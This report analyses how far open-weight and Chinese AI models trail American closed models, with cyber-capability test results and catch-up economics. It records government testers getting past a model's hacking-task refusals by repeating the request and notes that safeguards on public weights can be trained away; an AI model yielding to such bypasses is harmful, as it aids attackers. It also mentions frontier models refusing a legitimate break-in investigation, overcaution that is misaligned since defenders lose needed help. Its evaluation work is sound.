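# How long a lead in frontier AI matters for security, export controls and release timing

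## What is a lead in frontier AI, and over whom?

A lead in frontier artificial intelligence is the time between when an AI model first reaches a given level of ability and when a rival model first matches it. In 2026, a few American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, build the strongest models. Chinese companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot AI are some months behind and publish many of their models for anyone to download. The length of that delay matters in deciding when a developer should release a model, which countries may buy advanced chips, and whether the leading companies can slow down without being overtaken.

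A case from April 2026 shows why a lead of months matters. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found, within a few weeks, thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

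That head start lasts only until others have a comparable model. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking skills, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research on such models. So a developer whose model finds serious flaws may expect a similar one to be free to download in about half a year. Whether that is enough time depends on what defenders have to do in it and on whom the developer is ahead of.

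### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far. Which models qualify changes quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was Anthropic's second-best model by April.

A company trains a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the model responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the file of weights private, and people can use the model only through a service. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, through its ChatGPT Work product, its coding tool and its developer interface (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, and anyone can run it or change it.

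Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are trained into the model, such as refusing certain requests, and others operate outside it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, usually answers when the company's filters flag a request as risky cybersecurity work, and the company keeps 30 days of data by default for safety monitoring. A developer can also ban an account or withdraw a closed model. Access to the earlier Fable 5 stopped after its launch and later resumed.

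A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over access to it, and so can no longer monitor its use or ban accounts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why. People can copy and share the weights and run the model on private machines, where the developer can't see their requests. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can often easily train it not to. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times.

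Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model page shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones. Many of those downloads may be repeats, so the figure is not a count of users. Still, every copy already made would keep working if Z.ai deleted the page. At launch, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer's main chance to limit an open-weight model therefore comes before it publishes the weights. Moonshot, for example, cut hacking data from its Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

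GLM-5.3 is free to download, but running it costs money. Its 753 billion parameters, at one byte each, fill about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. It needs compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models, but users can rent this cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with the older GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.6.

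Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve protection or harm, because people must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Safeguards cannot always separate the two uses. According to Axios, the AI company Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American frontier models had refused to help.

How much harm such a skill can do depends partly on autonomy, the ability to carry out a long task without human help. AISI tests autonomy on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. The institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to do this. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and then stalled. The network has no active defenders, so even completing the attack would not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

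The models below recur throughout. Fable and Mythos models with the same number are one underlying model with different safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Are the weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April, selected organisations only | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June, Mythos 5 for selected organisations only | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June | Yes |
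| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | Yes, from 27 July |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August | Yes, after a planned delay of two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September, selected organisations first | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October | Yes, promised by 4 November |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November, Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations only | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | No |

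### Four different leads

There are at least four kinds of lead in AI, and they can differ in length on the same day, though people tend to treat them as a single lead in public debate.

Arguments about national power and chip exports depend on the lead of American developers over Chinese ones. Even this lead varies by skill. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By those comparisons, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber capabilities.

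Closed models also lead open-weight ones. People easily confuse this lead with the contest between the United States and China, since CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared. But the two leads raise different worries. A Chinese model that stayed on its developer's servers would matter a great deal to the US government but not much to a hospital that fears extortion by a criminal gang. The hospital would have more reason to worry if the weights were made public, because the gang would then have the model too.

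Chinese companies have begun to launch strong models a short time before publishing the weights for download. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, 2026) and published the weights eleven days later (Lv, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, 2026). It promised the weights of its next model within twelve days in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access.

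A laboratory's internal model is usually ahead of the models it sells, and outsiders can seldom see this lead. Anthropic's partners had been working with Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, and the company's own staff must have had it longer. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests once it determined that the model's hacking skills might reach the "critical" level of its risk framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such a delay lengthens the internal lead. It can also distort published figures, because AISI's comparison of open and closed models measures the time between release dates. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a rival releases an equally capable model in July. The measured lag is three months, though the company had the capability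 six months before the rival's release. If the rival also held its model back, the true lead is shorter than six months.

In the fourth kind of lead, defenders vetted by a developer have access to more capable AI than attackers can get. A company can create this lead with a single model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a protective or biomedical purpose can apply for Mythos. The two perform almost equally outside the guarded fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The defenders' advantage is therefore almost entirely in cybersecurity and biology, and it lasts until attackers find a way around the safeguards or obtain an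 equally strong model that has none.

Defenders without vetted access, including some small firms, have the same choice as criminals, between a closed model with safeguards and an open-weight model without them. Hugging Face chose the open-weight model. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its scheme to three levels of access that security teams can apply for, which helps teams that know about it and qualify.

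In the first half of 2026, closed models' lead over open-weight models shrank, while vetted defenders' lead over attackers grew. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the closed frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. Until April, security teams using Anthropic's models had Opus 4.6 at best, and attackers could use it too. Then the Glasswing partners received Mythos Preview, which, together with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded since it began tracking in 2023. By the time GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, those partners had been using a much stronger model for over two months.

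### Months behind and points behind

Some of the confusion comes from measuring a lead in two different units. On a graph of capability over time, the leader's line rises above and to the left of the follower's. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines at a given level of capability, measured in months. The capability gap is the vertical distance between them on a given date, measured in points on whatever scale the graph uses.

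If the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, but τ months later, then the gap on any date *t* is

L(*t*) − L(*t* − τ)

where L is the leader's capability. In words, the gap equals whatever the leader has gained in the last τ months. Take a leader that improves by one point a month and a follower six months behind. The gap is six points. Now the leader speeds up to two points a month and the follower, still six months behind, goes through the same change half a year later. The gap grows to twelve points while the lag has not moved by a day. If the leader instead stood still for six months, the gap would close completely, although the follower was never any faster.

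In real data, too, the lag in time and the gap in capability have grown at different rates. Epoch AI calculated that in October 2025 the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months, or around seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For the first months of 2026, it put the averages at four months and eight points. The lag in months had grown by a third and the gap in points by about a seventh.

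The gap on a single test can change within weeks. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks. In August 2026 Z.ai reported scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Fable 5, a gap of 23.6 points. Less than three weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. This widened GLM-5.3's gap to the best model to 45.6 points. The scores come from two different companies, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap clearly grew. Because no model can score above 100%, this test can no longer measure further progress by the leader.

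On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, Z.ai's figures put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Fable 5, at 84.5% to 83.8%. The Chinese model may have caught up at finding flaws while remaining well behind at exploiting them, but Z.ai lists Fable 5 with its fallback on, so the weaker Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the questions. If it did, Fable 5's score reflects what the public could get from Anthropic, and Anthropic's own engineers or a vetted partner could probably have got better results.

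For a defender, the gap indicates how much more a vetted security team can do today than an attacker with a downloaded model, and the lag indicates how long that advantage will last. The lag cannot be known until the follower catches up. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 after about four months, but no open-weight model had yet matched Mythos Preview. AISI cautioned that its result could not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the jump.

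## How long are the leads today, and how are they measured?

To measure a lag, researchers take a follower's score on a test, find the earliest leading model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparing models from different years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

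Even for one model on one index, the length of the lead depends on when the count ends. K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 appeared. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the best one available for download matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier. That gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open-weight release. For a hospital worried about criminals, the most important figure is the 64 days until the weights were public, because nobody outside Moonshot could run the model privately before then. The 52 days are a better measure of how close Moonshot is to Anthropic.

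Raschka counted to the day of publication in the same way and got 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo, which Amazon published on 1 December 2026. The figures show no steady trend. Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, trails K3.1 Pro by about three months, so Chinese developers are ahead among models that anyone can download.

Gaps in points fluctuate much more. On a different Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's (2026) *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reported the company's estimate that publishing the weights would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November, and by 4 December K3.1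 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Because gaps in points can change this quickly, they should be quoted with the week they were measured.

### Putting many tests on one scale

No single test can track AI progress for long, because new models get nearly full marks on old tests and old models score close to zero on new ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore sets the best result of each era at 100 and scores the era's other models against it. On this scale, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5.

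The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers all eras at once by means of a statistical model. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark, or standard test, has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise as models pass that difficulty. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the benchmark's slope, α, were 0.1, a model ten points above that difficulty would score 73%, and one 20 points above it would score 88%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale, as long as other models connect their tests. The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

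In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the open-weight and closed frontiers back to January 2023 and found an average lag of 3.5 months, reported in the headline as "around 3 months", with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it reported a lag of four months, or eight points. The increase is poor evidence that the lag is growing, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI switched from averaging over capability levels to averaging over days.

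The two numbers for 2026 look inconsistent with each other. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gap of eight points corresponds to

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

and not four. A recent burst of progress would explain the difference, but there was none. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, which works out at about 13 points a year.

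Most of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random redraws of its benchmark results, each leaving some results out and repeating others. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of these redraws, which is a generous rule for followers. Requiring the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher raised the average lag from four months to six.

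Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so on these scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the interval around K2.6's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could have tied with models released much later than Gemini 3 Pro.

The remaining one-month discrepancy is small enough to be noise. Epoch AI gives the gap as 7 to 11 points with 90% confidence, or six to nine and a half months at 14 points a year. Six months is the better figure for how long a follower takes to actually reach the leader's old level. The four-month figure is the age of the newest closed model that the data cannot reliably distinguish from the best open-weight one.

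CAISI, which tests models for the US government, builds a similar scale from its own tests, described in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved half the tasks at some level of difficulty would then solve ten out of eleven. The lags on this scale are longer than Epoch AI's headline figures. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in June.

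### Public tests and private tests

The measured lead probably depends more on the kind of test than on the statistical method. An analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available.

For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later, which matches Raschka's 130 days. The result is based on about 110 such crossings. The lag was shortest around the time of R1 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gave almost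 the same curve from July 2024 onwards, so for most of this period closed models' lead over open-weight ones was also their lead over China's open-weight developers.

Public tests favour followers because questions can leak into the training data, or a company can keep adjusting its model until the score goes up. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do more of this adjusting, and warns that its estimate of the lead may therefore be too short.

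GLM-5.2 is a clear example. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, it scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, not far below GPT-5.5's 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7% to GPT-5.5's 78.0%. CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on its private software test. Some of the contrast may arise because SWE-Bench leaves less room at the top, but that is unlikely to explain why a model Z.ai placed above Opus 4.7 came out below Opus 4.6.

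Private tests also have faults, which tend to make the lag look too long. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a subtle error in the host's set-up can lower the score without anyone noticing. Most benchmarks also cover more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a given score early by luck. Some "private" tests are only partly private. OpenAI, for example, has had access to material from the mathematics test FrontierMath, which may have helped its scores.

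I would not expect practical work to show a shorter lag than the private tests do.

 

Large closed developers have more business customers and learn from them where their models fail. This helps with real tasks more than with exam questions, but nobody has measured the effect properly. The lag also differs between skills for no obvious reason. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models trailed by about seven months in September 2026, according to Epoch AI.

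The lag can seem to disappear on a favourable test. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with the lead of six to 12 months that had reassured American officials and executives. A week later, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking.

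### The lag in hacking skills

AISI's July 2026 study, the fullest public measurement of the cyber lag, gave the range of four to seven months. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking codes. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

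GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The newsletter Import AI (2026) read the V4-Pro result less favourably and placed the model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. On that reading, the lag could be up to about eight months.

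The upper end of the range comes from the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled at the level of Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag here was therefore more than seven months, so the range describes only GLM-5.2.

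The lag was longer on long autonomous attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats this as the weaker of its two findings because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for one particular step or because they could not keep a long plan going.

Open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. A full run on the network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro. These are list prices, and real costs may differ, but an attacker could make many more attempts with V4-Pro for the same money. This comparison gave every model the same number of attempts, so a comparison at equal cost might show a shorter lag.

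The six-to-ten-month figure for the earlier lag comes from AISI's unpublished tests. The newer study supports the view that the cyber lag shrank, but it covers only two open-weight models, so it is weak evidence for a trend.

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The technology site TechInformed points out that the evaluators had given K3 initial access to the network, which was deliberately vulnerable.

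K3 also scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The test's most valuable result is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 never did.

The two institutes compared K3 with the newest American models but did not give a lag in months. The news site The Decoder thought the result fitted the pattern of a four-to-seven-month lag. That may be right, but the published scores are not enough to confirm it. The testers could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

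In October 2026, Epoch AI used a cyber-specific version of its index and found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If that lag is counted from the model's launch on 14 August, GLM-5.3 matches the frontier of January or early February, around the time of Opus 4.6. AISI and CAISI had already put the older GLM-5.2 at that level, so on that count the evaluators disagree by a whole model generation about how good Z.ai's models are at hacking.

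In July, AISI left open whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The newest evidence is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, which reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, almost five months later. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while the skills available to everyone had risen. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that a successful attack cost about $42 and that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks.

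The five-month estimate depends on Mythos 5 being the right model to compare with. Anthropic's partners already had Mythos Preview on 7 April, and if that model could do equally well on the new networks, the lag would be seven months. But Moonshot had deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the company's own lag behind Anthropic may be shorter than the test suggests.

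### Weak testing and unreleased models

A test can only show what testers manage to get out of a model through elicitation, which includes finding good instructions, tools and settings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without an instruction that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special effort to tune the open-weight models in its July study and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers who have the weights can keep tuning for months after the testers finish, which makes the real lag shorter than the measured one.

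CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so its figures compare open-weight models with the full abilities of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which vetted users may get. Members of the public get less, so for them the lead over open-weight models is smaller, at least in hacking.

Leaving out unreleased models, by contrast, makes the lead look shorter than it is. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Kimi K3's lag of 95 days is counted from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview scored as high, counting from its announcement on 7 April would make the lag 111 days. Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public scores, and it acknowledges that leading companies do not always release their best ones.

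The cyber estimates vary less than the general ones. Since July 2026, most have fallen between four and seven months, although the testers used different tests and open-weight models. General estimates range from two to ten months. A company or government preparing defenses against hacking should plan on four or five months, because the longer figures come from harder tasks or weaker open-weight models, and the next open-weight release may do better.

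In the table, "closed" means the lead of closed models over open-weight ones, and "US" means the lead of American models over Chinese ones.

| Lead | Domain | Date | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | General | October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months | Epoch AI: ECI, average since 2023 |
| Closed | General | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the strict count | Epoch AI: ECI, average for January to May |
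| Closed | General, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months | First crossings of score levels on nine benchmarks |
| Closed | General, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months | First crossings of score levels on eight benchmarks |
| Closed | General | December 2026 | 64 days at publication, 93 days by 3 December | Raschka: Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Closed | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI: furniture assembly test |
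| US | General | Spring 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI's combined scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as reported by Digital Watch |
| US | General | July 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI: combined scale, GLM-5.2 |
| US | Cyber | July 2026 | About 4 months | CAISI: combined cyber scale, GLM-5.2 |
| Closed | Cyber, short tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | AISI: 70 tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Closed | Cyber, long attacks | July 2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro | AISI: 32-step simulated network |
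| Closed | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI: cyber version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 |
| Closed | Cyber, long attacks | December 2026 | Almost 5 months | AISI: three new networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5 |

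## Why do followers catch up within months?

Chinese developers have a fraction of their American rivals' compute but still match their models within about four to ten months, in large part because any given level of capability costs less to reach every year. Followers also benefit from published methods and from researchers who change employers. They can also train on the leading models' outputs, use those models as research assistants, or steal them.

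### Falling training costs

Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute such falls to better chips, which double the computing a dollar buys about every two years, and to new methods that need less computing for the same result.

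Cheaper training has two effects, a distinction adapted from work by Tucker and colleagues (2020) on training data. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and developers at every budget, including the largest, can train a better model than before (the performance effect). Suppose a model can write working attacks on software once it passes some level of performance. The company that spends the most gets there first. Later a mid-sized company can afford a model with the same skill, and eventually an individual can, but by then the big company has a much stronger model. Followers fully catch up only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps much.

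Both effects have since shown up in the data. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, but Chinese models have caught up to the earlier frontier after seven months on average. The frontier also sped up, with the best score rising almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

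SemiAnalysis thinks followers are getting quicker. It divides recent history into eras, each opened by a closed model with a new skill, and measures how long open-weight models took to match that first model. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model to reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5, which opened the current era of models that carry out long tasks on a computer. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era, but GLM-5.2 took six months to match GPT-5.2, the other leading model at the start of the current era. The leaders have also sped up, from a new model every 120 days to one every 51 days. They released about two more models while open-weight models were catching up with the first one in the reasoning era, and about three more in the current era.

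### How long catching up should take

A short formula turns falling costs into a lag. Suppose the leader needs an amount of compute F to reach some level, and better methods and data divide that requirement by a factor *a* every year. After *t* years the requirement is F/*a*^*t*. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute can afford it once *a*^*t* = R, so the catch-up time in years is

ln R / ln *a*

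With R = 9 and *a* = 3, the follower needs two years. A ratio of that size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Yet the observed lags are less than half what the formula predicts.

The value of *a* is the most obvious thing to doubt. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put it at 3 or 4, but they support that range less than their agreement suggests. One is a study of models from 2012 to 2023 that covers only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third measures the price of running models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

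Much of the recent progress has come from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) takes this stage into account and estimates *a* at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. At 10, the follower catches up in about eleven months, but the range allows anything from seven months to more than three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) has a central estimate of 6, which gives 15 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

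These figures mostly describe progress at the frontier, and followers may improve faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each score on a general index between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold a year by the median and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. After considering other evidence, the author estimated 20-fold a year, which would cut the catch-up time to nine months.

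A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. It is harder to answer the objection that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Using this rate to explain catching up is also somewhat circular, because it measures how fast followers catch up without separating the causes, and includes whatever they gained by copying leaders or training on their outputs.

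The formula has another fault, which is that it holds the follower's compute fixed. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Epoch AI found that Chinese developers had fallen only slightly further behind in training compute. If the follower's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the catch-up time becomes

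ln R / (ln *a* + ln *g*)

With *a* = 10 and *g* = 5, the follower catches up in seven months. Training compute seems to have grown more slowly in 2025, but even if it only doubles each year, the follower catches up in nine months. Ordinary progress and growing budgets can therefore account for most of the observed lag.

| Assumption, with R = 9 | *a* | *g* | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate of progress | 3 | 1 | 24 months |
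| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 6 | 1 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best estimate | 10 | 1 | 11 months |
| Low end of Epoch AI's range | 2 | 1 | 38 months |
| High end of Epoch AI's range | 50 | 1 | 7 months |
| MIRI's rate for followers | 20 | 1 | 9 months |
| Best estimate, follower's compute doubles yearly | 10 | 2 | 9 months |
| Best estimate, follower's compute grows fivefold | 10 | 5 | 7 months |

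Small followers, however, gain less from some algorithmic improvements than large developers do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that just two improvements could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both give larger efficiency gains the more compute a developer uses. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that progress at a small, fixed budget is roughly half as fast as the usual figures imply. The experiments used far less compute than any modern model, so nobody knows how much this slows a company the size of Moonshot. It should matter more to a university or a criminal gang, although a gang could use a model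 published by Moonshot instead of training its own.

The formula fits DeepSeek-R1 less well. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. If R1 caught up in 4.3 months, as the benchmark crossings suggest, *a* would have to be about 600. By SemiAnalysis's stricter count, an updated R1 caught up after 8.5 months, so *a* would have to be about 26 if the update took little extra compute. Both values are well above the best estimate for ordinary progress, so DeepSeek probably gained something from OpenAI's work.

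### Published methods and moving staff

By releasing a model, a leader at least shows rivals what can be done. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but rivals then knew that training a model to reason at length was worth the money, and several had reasoning models within months. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information.

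A follower can use published methods instead of discovering them itself. American companies now publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy slows copying, but followers can still see what a released model can do.

Even perfect copying takes time. A new training run may last three months, during which the leader keeps improving its own models. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If they could simply copy the leaders' recipes, they would not need so many experiments.

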